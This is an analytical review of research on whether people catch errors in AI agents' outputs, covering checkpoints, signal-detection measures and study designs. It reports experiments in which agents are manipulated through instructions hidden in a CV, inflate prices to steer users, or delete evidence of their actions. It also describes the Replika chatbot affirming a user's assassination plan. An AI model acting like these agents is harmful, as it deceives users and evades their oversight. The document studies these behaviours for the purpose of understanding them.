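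In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. In one travel-planning task, the list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A user could catch this only by opening the right step and comparing the list with the screenshot. Seven of the eight participants disliked having to wait until the end to confirm the work.

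The longer a user waits to check an agent's work, the more likely it is to contain an error. If *q*ₖ is the chance that the agent gets step *k* right, the chance that it gets all of the first *n* steps right is *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a five-step task with chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, which leaves a 32% chance of a correct result. Their model adds up the time needed to confirm a step and, for each place where the first error might be, the time to find it, correct it and redo what followed. They then choose the checkpoints with the lowest expected total. In this example, if all these times are equal, a user who has confirmed step 1 should check again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

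When 48 people tried checkpoints chosen in this way, they finished 13.54% faster than with a single check at the end. But this is a gain in time, and the agents' errors in the experiment had a clear right answer, so the result doesn't show that people would notice a subtler problem at a checkpoint.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose changes to wording as well as timing. Models could flag uncertain answers, and interfaces could display a system's limits or require an extra click before an important action. In the checking rule, a good display lowers *c* or raises *d*. Suppose the agent puts "I assumed you meant Saturday the 12th" at the top of its report, so that a check costs $1 instead of $10 and finds 80% of errors instead of 40%. With $500 at stake, the check is now worth $8, well above its $1 cost. Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations often failed in earlier experiments because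 checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

But a display can also raise people's confidence without giving them a better way to check the output. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that describing a system as "reasoning" or "understanding" can help people use it, but can also lead them to defer to it beyond what it has shown it can do. A trace full of sensible-sounding reasons might have that effect. The evidence on the cause is thin, however. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave never tested whether human-like cues produce surrender. Honest expressions of doubt face a more basic obstacle, because current models cannot reliably estimate their own uncertainty, so a confidence score may be wrong and users may misjudge it as well as the output.

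### Osler's objection: beliefs that user and system build together

In all three views, an error starts in the system and passes to a person, who either catches it or doesn't. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that this leaves out false beliefs that form through the interaction between person and system. Osler draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking and remembering can extend across a person and their tools. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory.

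Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot instead. When asked for his favourite places in New York, the chatbot includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that doesn't exist, perhaps with a generated photograph of Otto standing in it. Otto may then seem to remember a visit. In Osler's terms, Otto has received a false statement, and the process by which he remembers has also gone wrong.

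In Osler's main case, the false belief began with the user. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had told Sarai, his Replika chatbot companion, that he was an assassin. Sarai's replies affirmed this and described his plan as wise. An assessment after his arrest found that he had psychosis. Osler argues that Sarai, unlike a notebook, could both help him plan and seem like a companion who shared his reality.

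This is awkward for all three views because there may be no false output to notice. The system's replies follow from a premise that the user supplied. He won't think to check that premise because he already believes it, and a source link or confidence score on the reply wouldn't test it. The same problem could arise with an ordinary agent. Suppose a user is convinced that a colleague is undermining her and asks an agent to collect the evidence from her email. The agent accurately quotes eight curt messages but doesn't mention the forty friendly ones because she didn't ask for them. As a result, she becomes more certain of something that may be false.

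Osler doubts that better safeguards will solve this, because systems depend on people's own accounts of their lives and often cannot verify them. Commercial pressure may also work against a fix. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* cites Osler on the backlash against the less flattering ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, after which OpenAI promised to make it "warmer and friendlier".

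The argument is conceptual, and its central case involves a man with a serious illness, so it does not show how often such beliefs form. Osler says the idea that Sarai helped turn Chail's delusion into action is speculative. Osler also accepts that asking for code may feel much less like talking to another person than discussing one's day does. The objection is therefore probably weaker for bookings and software than for advice, research on contested questions and anything that depends on the user's own story.

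### Where the views make different predictions

| | Acceptance by default | Selective checking | Better presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticing** | People miss most plausible errors, even when a check would be easy | People catch more errors when stakes are high and checks are cheap | The same person catches an error in one display and misses it in another |
| **Decisions** | Decisions improve when the agent is right and get worse when it is wrong | People gain overall, with heavy losses where they misjudge *p* or *d* | Losses shrink when the display makes errors easy to find |
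| **Learning** | People keep accepting fluent output after seeing it fail | People adjust to errors they discover, but not to silent ones | People learn if the system shows them how its outputs turned out |
| **Presentation** | Extra information helps little, and may add authority | It helps only if it makes checking cheaper or more effective | It helps substantially |
| **Transfer to real work** | Busy professionals make the same mistakes as people in experiments | Professionals check more where errors would cost them more | Results depend on the tools and procedures at each workplace |

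Some of these differences are matters of degree. Shaw and Nave expected money and feedback to weaken cognitive surrender, so evidence that incentives help would not refute their view. A better test is how many errors people still accept when the stakes are high, the check is easy and they know that the system can be wrong. Researchers also need to measure how often people accept correct outputs, because a warning that makes people reject more of everything may reduce overreliance without making them better at telling correct outputs from false ones.

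Evidence from outside the laboratory can be just as hard to assign to one view. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them, and interprets this as large-scale cognitive surrender. It argues that calculators and search engines did no comparable damage because they left the reasoning to the student. But students who only want to finish their homework might deliberately decide that the reasoning isn't worth their time, and the data could look much the same.

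## How studies measure the effect on people

To test these predictions, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong, including those nobody complained about. That information rarely exists in ordinary use, so most researchers create or select the errors themselves, and their method limits what they can conclude.

### Where the errors come from

In a common design, researchers plant errors in a working system. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had people program with a coding agent that sometimes delivered defective code. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes HAT-Lab, a platform for manipulating agents, for example by hiding instructions in a CV so that a hiring agent ranks the candidates wrongly. Participants can question the agent or test its work, much as they would at home, and the researchers know which errors are there to find. But the results depend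 heavily on which errors the researchers plant. In the programming study, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Researchers set a scripted agent's replies in advance, so all participants see the same output. They can also change one detail at a time, such as a source link. The simulated AI in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues offered this control. But a scripted agent can't answer unexpected questions, and asking questions is one way people find errors.

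Researchers can also run a model on many questions and select some that it gets wrong. Participants then see real errors in the model's own wording. But a model that is right 95% of the time may be wrong on half the questions in the experiment, so participants' overall accuracy means little unless the researchers calculate it separately for the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong.

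Studies can also show people finished runs. Reviewers get the request, the final report and perhaps the trace, and decide whether the agent succeeded. This is a cheap way to collect judgments on both good and bad runs. However, the reviewers know that their job is to find errors, and they don't need the result themselves. The design therefore measures whether people can find an error when they look for one, but not whether they would look without being asked.

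Workplace studies show how people use an agent when they have real work to finish. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) followed an agent in more than 20 teams at a technology company for five months, over 41,000 conversational turns. But a workplace has no answer key, so researchers can count only the errors people reported, not the ones they missed. The research team also used what it learned to improve the agent during the study, so any change in how users treated it by month five may have been due to changes in the agent.

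### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

Suppose two reviewers each read 200 reports, 100 of which are wrong. Reviewer A flags 60 of the wrong reports and 50 of the correct ones, while Reviewer B flags 40 of the wrong reports and 5 of the correct ones. A has the higher detection rate but flags correct reports almost as often as wrong ones, so a flag from A is weak evidence that a report is wrong.

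Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of discrimination:

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The theory assumes that every report arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the reviewer flags any report above a personal threshold. The amounts for correct reports form a bell curve, and those for wrong reports form a second curve of the same width, usually further towards the suspicious end. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.6) = 0.25 and *z*(0.05) = −1.64. The difference *d*′ is then the distance between the two curves:

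A: *d*′ = 0.25 − 0 = 0.25

B: *d*′ = −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39

A can barely tell wrong reports from correct ones, while B usually can. B catches fewer errors only because B flags so few reports. If B became suspicious enough to flag half of the correct reports, as A does, the model predicts that B would catch about 92 of the 100 wrong ones.

How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. Leaving out any rewards for correct decisions, its formula for the best threshold is

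β* = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

A reviewer should flag a report if the level of suspicion it raises is at least β* times as likely for a wrong report as for a correct one. If 4% of reports are wrong, a false alarm wastes $10 and a missed error costs $500, then β* = (96/4) × (10/500) = 0.48, so the reviewer should flag a lot of reports.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
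|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 5% |
| *d*′ | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Loss per 1,000 reports | $12,800 | $12,480 |
| Loss at the best threshold | about $9,600 | about $6,400 |

At these stakes, the two reviewers lose nearly the same amount, but for different reasons. B would lose less by flagging more reports. A can do no better than flag almost everything without a better way to tell wrong reports from correct ones. A bonus for catching errors might be enough to help B, while A probably needs a different display or more knowledge of the subject.

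Many studies can't make this distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 13 measured overreliance but only 8 measured underreliance. Measuring only overreliance makes any general tendency to accept the AI's advice look like a fault. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), however, this tendency improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person.

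Even with both rates, *d*′ is unreliable when each person sees only a few errors. Someone who catches three out of three has a detection rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number shown, giving 3.5 ÷ 4 = 87.5%, but three errors are still very few to judge a person by.

### What a first answer adds

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least some participants answered a question themselves, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. This design gives two measures. When people start wrong and the AI is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which they switch to the AI's answer. When they start right and the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which they keep their own answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers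 cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start, because the person would have given that answer anyway.

Like the framework of Guo, Wu and colleagues, the procedure of asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice fits exam questions better than tasks delegated to an agent. It may also change the behaviour it measures. Some designers make people think about a problem first to reduce overreliance, so experiments that require a first answer may underestimate how much people overrely when they don't have to give one.

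### How the measures can disagree

Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an error, but the question is itself a hint. If they ask during the task, the question may prompt a check that people would not otherwise have made. If they ask afterwards, people may have forgotten a brief doubt or may remember one they never had. Researchers can avoid the hint by waiting for people to mention the error unprompted, but then anyone who noticed it and didn't care is counted as not having noticed. Feedback can also act as a hint. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first results, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully.

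Behaviour is easier to record than awareness, but it is harder to interpret. In the programming study, participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference. Eye tracking gave contradictory results. Across all participants, successful tasks involved fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute. But the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed another made more fixations per minute on the task they got right. The overall pattern probably reflected differences between people more than differences in how carefully they looked.

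Self-reports also varied in usefulness. Participants were about equally confident whether or not they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were related to how much they checked, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's ratings across tasks. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others, so a survey comparing one person with another would have missed the connection.

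The final outcome is a reliable measure only if the answer key is trustworthy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers dealing with an AI agent. An automatic scorer checked whether the agent had left the company's database in the right state. The customers judged 70.6% of the failed runs to be successful, and 33% of the passed runs to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If the scorer was right, the customers could not tell failures from successes, since they doubted about 29% of failures and 33% of successes (a *d*′ of roughly −0.1). Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scorer, which accepts only an exact match and has known faults. But some customers may also have missed real failures, and the percentages alone can't separate these explanations.

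### Behavioural logs

Liu and colleagues went furthest in trying to infer overreliance from behaviour. Their 77 participants worked with the task on one side of the screen and the chatbot or a search engine on the other. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. Each of the three tasks called for a different kind of check. Participants could use common sense when ranking 15 items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, compare a summary with a 700-word article, and search the web when planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted a wrong ranking in the first task, 11 errors in the second and 20 in the third, and instructed the chatbot to defend them if challenged.

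They cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar windows. Of the 154 groups this produced, 54 passed tests of whether they predicted overreliance in data held back from the analysis, and 18 of those stood out as particularly high or low. The researchers then read typical sequences from these groups and described five patterns:

- In trip planning, people who overrelied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs that they didn't edit. Others pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
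- People who overrelied less often began by reading the task page, before turning to the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, people who overrelied went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- When summarising the article, people who overrelied scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text. Others changed individual words and phrases.
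- Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, questioned the chatbot and then adopted its wrong answer. One described discussing a disagreement with it until "it convinced me".

The last pattern shows why a pause is hard to interpret. In the programming study, time without typing was associated with finding the defect, but here a long pause came before accepting the error. The nine people would have looked careful in a log that recorded only hesitation. They seem to have sensed a problem, but they raised their doubts with the source of the error.

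These patterns are correlations and may have other causes, such as the 15-minute limit on each task, which could push anyone towards copying and pasting. In the summary and travel tasks, overreliance was the share of planted errors left in the final text, so a participant who cut a sentence to save space got the same credit as one who spotted the error in it. Liu and colleagues avoided asking about confidence or thoughts during the tasks because this might have changed people's behaviour. In their pilot tests, people told to think aloud either stopped talking or, if supervised, found the task more demanding. The researchers instead used accounts that participants wrote after each task, which were often vague.

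### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the user. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 397 tasks, including airline bookings, coding and bargaining, in which GPT-4.1 plays the people involved. It answers the agent's questions, comments on drafts, and approves or blocks risky actions. Across five agent models, the average success rate was 8.4 percentage points higher with this simulated partner than without it.

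Four people reviewed a sample of 79 scenarios from the benchmark, with three ratings for each. The average score was 18.1 out of 20, and 91.1% passed. The reviewers judged whether the scenarios were realistic, well constructed and useful, but not whether GPT-4.1 responds to an agent as a person would. Wu and colleagues also describe a plan for people to audit 600 of the AI judge's ratings, but they give no results.

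A further test used 60 of the tasks to compare four models as the simulated user. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 15.0% alone and 26.7% to 40.0% with a simulated user, depending on the model. The largest gain was more than twice the smallest. The simulated user's personality could matter even more. In bargaining, success rates differed by 63 percentage points between the best and worst of three personalities.

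Agreement between simulators is weak evidence about people if the simulators share the same habits, and they appear to. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested the same agent on the same 165 tasks with human customers and with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The simulators gave more information at the start, and the GPT-4o simulator was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. The simulators also pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, but the researchers measured this by matching words across whole conversations, so they could not tie each reaction to a particular error.

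That last habit is a serious problem for research on false reports, where the main question is whether the user objects, and it may be hard to fix. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote instructions to make one simulator act more like their participants, some features improved, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulators also imitated some groups less accurately, particularly speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

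A more careful approach checks whether simulated participants reproduce results already found in people. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) does this with published experiments, and scores only hypotheses that later human studies support. For a new kind of agent, there may be no such results to compare with. Simulated users can still show cheaply where an agent fails when its user is vague or changes the goal, but they can't show what share of people would notice a false report from the agent.

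### Recurring weaknesses

The experiments with real people have weaknesses of their own, and these don't all bias the results in the same direction.

| Weakness | Example | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are too frequent | In the programming study, four of every six tasks started with defective code | People grow suspicious, so the study overestimates how often they would notice rare errors |
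| Stakes are low | One participant in that study said a high-stakes task would get more checking | The study underestimates checking when errors are costly |
| Participants are not experts | 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers | The study may underestimate what specialists catch |
| Tasks are short | Liu and colleagues allowed 15 minutes per task | Time pressure reduces checking, but boredom and habit have no time to set in |
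| Samples are small | If 8 of 20 people catch an error, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60% | The result may be wrong in either direction |
| The models are old | Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 | Newer agents may make fewer errors that are harder to spot |

Small samples are a particular problem in research on agents because each session takes a long time and may need special equipment. The programming study had 36 participants, while the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 on average. Studies with larger samples have often been less realistic. Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

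Studies with planted errors should stay relevant longer than those that rely on a model's own mistakes, because a planted error, such as a wrong ticket price, doesn't depend on which model is used. But researchers choose errors that seem plausible at the time. If newer agents rarely get prices wrong and more often fail to state an assumption, an experiment full of wrong prices will measure a skill that users need less often.

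## Do people notice errors that nothing points out?

Judging by two experiments with agents, people usually don't notice these errors. In one, people who wrote software with a coding agent repaired 39% of the errors that produced no warning. In the other, people used agents that a third party had manipulated, and when they were warned only at the start, they noticed something odd in 8.6% of runs. Most people in the programming experiment did check the agent's work, and the way those checks failed helps explain the low repair rate.

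Earlier experiments mostly asked people to judge text. In one, 419 people rated the accuracy of passages written by a chatbot. A warning about hallucinations lowered their ratings of hallucinated passages without significantly changing their ratings of genuine ones. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) used a similar test with 560 people, some of whom saw web search results or ran their own searches. People who receive finished work from an agent, however, are usually not asked to rate its accuracy.

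### Silent errors in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks, such as adding up what each member of a club owes. For each task, they read the requirements, asked the agent to write the code and ran automatic checks, which the code had to pass before participants could move on. They could also read and edit the code, try it on their own examples or question the agent. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, so passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

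Each participant had two tasks with correct code, two with a silent error and two with a visible one. The visible errors were hard to miss, because the checks failed, a comment explained the problem and participants couldn't continue until the checks passed. The silent errors passed the checks, so to find one, participants had to read the code closely, think through the requirements or run their own test.

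Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). For 34 of the 43 errors they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A pass on the checks justified much less confidence than that. The experiment had as many tasks with silent errors as tasks with correct code, and both kinds passed at the first attempt, so code that passed straight away was wrong half the time. Participants could not have known this figure at the start, but the instructions had told them not to treat a pass as proof.

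Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself, and extra time didn't always help. One task was to merge overlapping class times, but the agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting then. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, but only one of the 12 who received the silent error repaired it. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the task about members' bills, where nine of 12 repaired the error, possibly because the requirements mentioned refunds. That gave people something definite to test, whereas few people think to test what happens when one class ends exactly as another starts.

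### From checking to repair

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. For a member with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, it would give a total of $50 instead of $0. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose this error. Testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not expose it either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To succeed, a participant had to test a refund, see that the total was wrong and correct the code.

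Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent error:

| Stage | Example from the billing task | Both rounds (71 errors) | Round 1 (36 errors) | Round 2 (35 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made any extra check | Reruns the supplied example | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | Tests a cancelled charge | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the error | Tests a $50 charge with a $50 refund | 35 | 15 | 20 |
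| Recognised the error | Sees that the total should be $0 | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Repaired the error | Makes the code subtract refunds | 26 | 9 | 17 |

Participants repaired two more errors without a targeted check, for example by reading the code, for a total of 28 repaired errors. If those two count as noticed, participants noticed 32 of the 71 errors, or 45%.

Only six of the 43 misses came from people who did nothing beyond the required checks. In 28 others, participants made extra checks that produced no evidence of the error. Most of these checks were generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its work, but five tested for a real risk other than the actual error. In another five cases, participants had evidence of the error but misread it. In the last four, they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

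Some participants also left part of the checking to the agent. One pasted in the requirements and asked it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that code often gets wrong), and another had it write tests and then ran them. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. But an agent that handles refunds incorrectly may write tests that expect the same incorrect behavior, and its code will then pass them. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, although the requirements said that capitalization shouldn't matter. The participant tried a mixed example, and the code failed.

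Between the two rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent errors they repaired rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). They were no more likely to make an extra check in Round 2, since about nine in ten had already done so in Round 1, but they were better at interpreting what they found. When they produced evidence of an error, they recognised the error in 11 of 15 cases in Round 1 and in 19 of 20 in Round 2. After adjustment for task difficulty, only the gains in recognition and repair were statistically significant. These gains may reflect practice, but participants had also seen from their results that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, which is feedback that someone using an agent at home rarely gets.

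The study gives no false-alarm rate for the tasks with correct code, so the gain in Round 2 may partly reflect greater suspicion of all code, although general suspicion isn't enough to repair a specific error.

### Alertness after a visible error

Overall, participants were no better at repairing silent errors after they had seen an agent fail. They repaired 39% of silent errors that came before the visible error in a round, and 40% of those that came after.

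Timing seemed to matter, though. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after the visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people alert for a short time and that a single success is enough to reassure them. One participant said in an interview that an obvious error had made later outputs seem suspect.

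This evidence is weak because the 11 tasks came from only six people. A difference this large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty (p = 0.046), and it remained after adjusting for task difficulty. The counts are also inconsistent, because the two groups contain 13 repaired errors, while 40% of 35 is 14. If the missing repair belongs to the smaller group, that group's result doubles from one of 11 to two of 11.

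Fading alertness also doesn't explain the pattern very well. If the effect of a visible error wore off, the repair rate should return to the 39% that participants achieved before seeing one in that round, but it fell to 9%. Either a success after a failure reassures people so much that they check less well than before, or those six people were unlucky or less skilled. The increase from 39% to 50% immediately after a visible error is modest and could easily be chance in groups of this size.

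### When a third party has manipulated the agent

An attacker can choose an error that is hard to find, whereas an accidental one may be easy to find if someone looks in the right place. *Are You Sure?* tested whether people notice manipulation by having 303 people recruited online work with agents on its HAT-Lab platform. The agents were set up as if a third party had manipulated them. Each person completed three of nine scenarios in about 40 minutes. The scenarios included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email and booking travel, where the agent inflated a competitor's price to steer the user towards a preferred seller.

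The researchers compared three warnings. Some participants saw a notice once, at the start. Others saw a small reminder beside every reply. A third group got an alert whenever the agent produced suspicious output, and had to acknowledge it before continuing. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

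| Warning | All participants | IT and technical workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% (47 of 549 runs) | 6.8% (14 of 207) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| A reminder beside each reply | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| An alert that interrupts | 25.0% (45 of 180) | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

The percentages come from *Are You Sure?*, but the counts are reconstructed because the paper gives two sets of group sizes. Its description of the method gives randomly assigned groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but only the second reproduces the published rates, and only if each person counts three times, once per scenario. The 183 people with the notice then account for 549 runs, and 47 of those is 8.6%, a figure that no whole number of people out of 183 gives.

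The paper's abstract says that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but that figure is the share of runs under the weakest warning, not the share of people. A larger but still low share of participants, 28% (85 of 303), noticed something in at least one of their three scenarios.

The comparison between warnings may also be biased. The group sizes are consistent with the researchers having moved 82 people from the two stronger-warning groups to the notice group. If those people were moved because they never saw the stronger warnings, the people who remained may have been more attentive to begin with, which would make the stronger warnings look more effective than they were.

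The published rates include no runs with an unmanipulated agent. If people also answer "yes" or "unsure" after 8.6% of ordinary runs, then those with the notice couldn't tell a manipulated agent from a normal one. The stronger warnings might likewise have just made people more suspicious in general. The share of runs in which people correctly described what was wrong rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert, which is some evidence against this explanation. But an alert that appears at the suspicious moment also shows people where to look.

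The results with the notice are the most relevant to errors that nothing points out. Only 24% of the people who were supposed to see the notice noticed it, so most of this group were effectively working without a warning. They had also watched a tutorial that encouraged them to focus on the task, as people normally would. One participant explained afterwards, "I didn't notice any risk alerts as I was more focused on solving problems."

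Before the experiment, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, but some of these checks were narrow. One person looked only for simple syntax errors and trusted the AI with the logic. Another checked the first few items and, if they matched, trusted the rest. Either habit would catch a careless agent more easily than a manipulated one whose work is mostly correct.

The interrupting alert helped far more in some scenarios than in others. The share of runs in which people noticed something rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert for a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel booking and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The researchers attribute this to the effort of verification, since people can inspect a letter at a glance but have to compare travel prices. The email agent also deleted the evidence of what it had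 done, so a user who stopped to look might have found nothing. The alert group had only 60 people, so each alert rate comes from about 20 runs.

Warnings could also reassure people. Participants who missed the manipulation despite a reminder or an alert often said they trusted agents more afterwards, and one said the alert improved "my overall sense of safety". Over 90% of those in these two groups who did notice something said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers did not test them again to see whether they were.

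### Do experts do worse?

In *Are You Sure?*, IT and technical workers noticed something in 12.3% of runs, compared with 15.2% for everyone else. The paper describes this as an "expert's paradox", in which people with technical expertise notice fewer manipulations than others. The difference is in the same direction under all three warnings, but it is small. If the two groups were equally good at noticing and each run were independent, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in six, after allowing for the warnings. Each person contributed three runs, so the runs are not independent and the evidence is weaker still.

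The "experts" were the 119 participants who worked in IT or technical jobs, so they weren't experts in most of the tasks and had no obvious advantage in judging a medical report or a travel booking. The two coding scenarios are a fairer test. In one, none of the professionals noticed anything wrong, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. In the second, 9.1% of the professionals and 13.5% of the others did. These percentages could represent only a few people, since three out of 37 is 8.1% and one out of 11 is 9.1%. The researchers also steered coding scenarios towards people with programming experience, so some of the "general users" may have been experienced programmers.

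The results for education support the claim somewhat better. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of runs, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0028), even allowing for the ten factors the researchers tested. But an advanced degree may have nothing to do with checking software, so the result is weak evidence about expertise in the task at hand.

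In the programming experiment, more skilled programmers repaired more of the silent errors. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own level, but the pattern fits the idea that finding an error depends on knowing what to test. People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were no better at finding the errors than people who rarely did.

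The two experiments' findings can both be true. Knowing the subject helps people spot bad work, but noticing that someone has manipulated an agent may take a kind of suspicion that technical training doesn't teach. HAT-Lab's results are too uncertain to show that expertise makes people worse at noticing manipulation.

In both experiments, people's confidence in their ability was a poor guide to whether they noticed problems. Before using HAT-Lab, about three quarters of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they were no more likely to do so than the others (8.0% against 8.9%). The paper argues that a sceptical "security mindset" matters more. Its evidence for this is mixed. People who noticed something had started with slightly less trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), but a different analysis in the paper found no relationship between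 initial trust and noticing. Low trust during a task strongly predicted noticing (23.2% against 7.0%), but people would also trust the agent less after noticing something odd.

### Fluent and friendly answers

The acceptance-by-default view holds that fluent language hides errors. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises an experiment in which the university's communication scientists tested this. Users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

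This result shows that good style can make up for bad content in people's ratings, but it doesn't show that people missed the errors. If they had missed all of them and preferred eloquence, they should have rated the eloquent chatbot higher. The ratings would also be equal if people noticed some errors and marked the eloquent chatbot down for them, but marked the other one down by the same amount for being curt. To find out whether people noticed the errors, researchers would need to compare all four combinations of style and accuracy and ask people which statements they believed.

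A friendly manner may have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar think that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment. Their finding is about trust, and Skitka's flight simulator experiment showed that people can rely on a system more than they trust it.

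Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, come closer to measuring reliance. They studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. People agreed with more of the chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warmer. But whether they checked an answer depended on the person, and some always checked while others never did. If this holds for agents, making an agent less warm might reduce agreement with its false reports without getting people who never check to start checking.

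### What failed checks mean for the three views

In the programming experiment, participants made at least one check that nobody required in 92% of cases. This contradicts the simple view that people accept whatever an agent gives them by default. The figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because participants wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze, they knew they were in a study, and the instructions had warned them about the automatic checks. In separate interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person described checking a few functions of an agent's program and carrying on without reading the code.

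A weaker version of the view fits the results better. People may look for a reason to feel that the work is fine and stop when they find one, such as passing checks, a rerun of the example or the agent's own assurance. This would explain why participants were so confident after missing an error, even though most had tried to check.

Selective checking explains well when people check. The interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task was unimportant or when the agent had been doing well. People can do this by choice or without noticing. One interviewee denied being unaware of it: "It is more of a discipline problem." Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

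The checking rule is worse at explaining whether people check well. If the supplied example contains no refund, rerunning it has no chance of finding the refund error (*d*, the chance that a check finds the error, is 0). The check is worth nothing, whether the error would cost $5 or $5 million. Participants who relied on such checks seem to have greatly overestimated *d*. They don't look lazy or indifferent, since they made the effort to check. Higher stakes would not help them unless they also changed what they checked.

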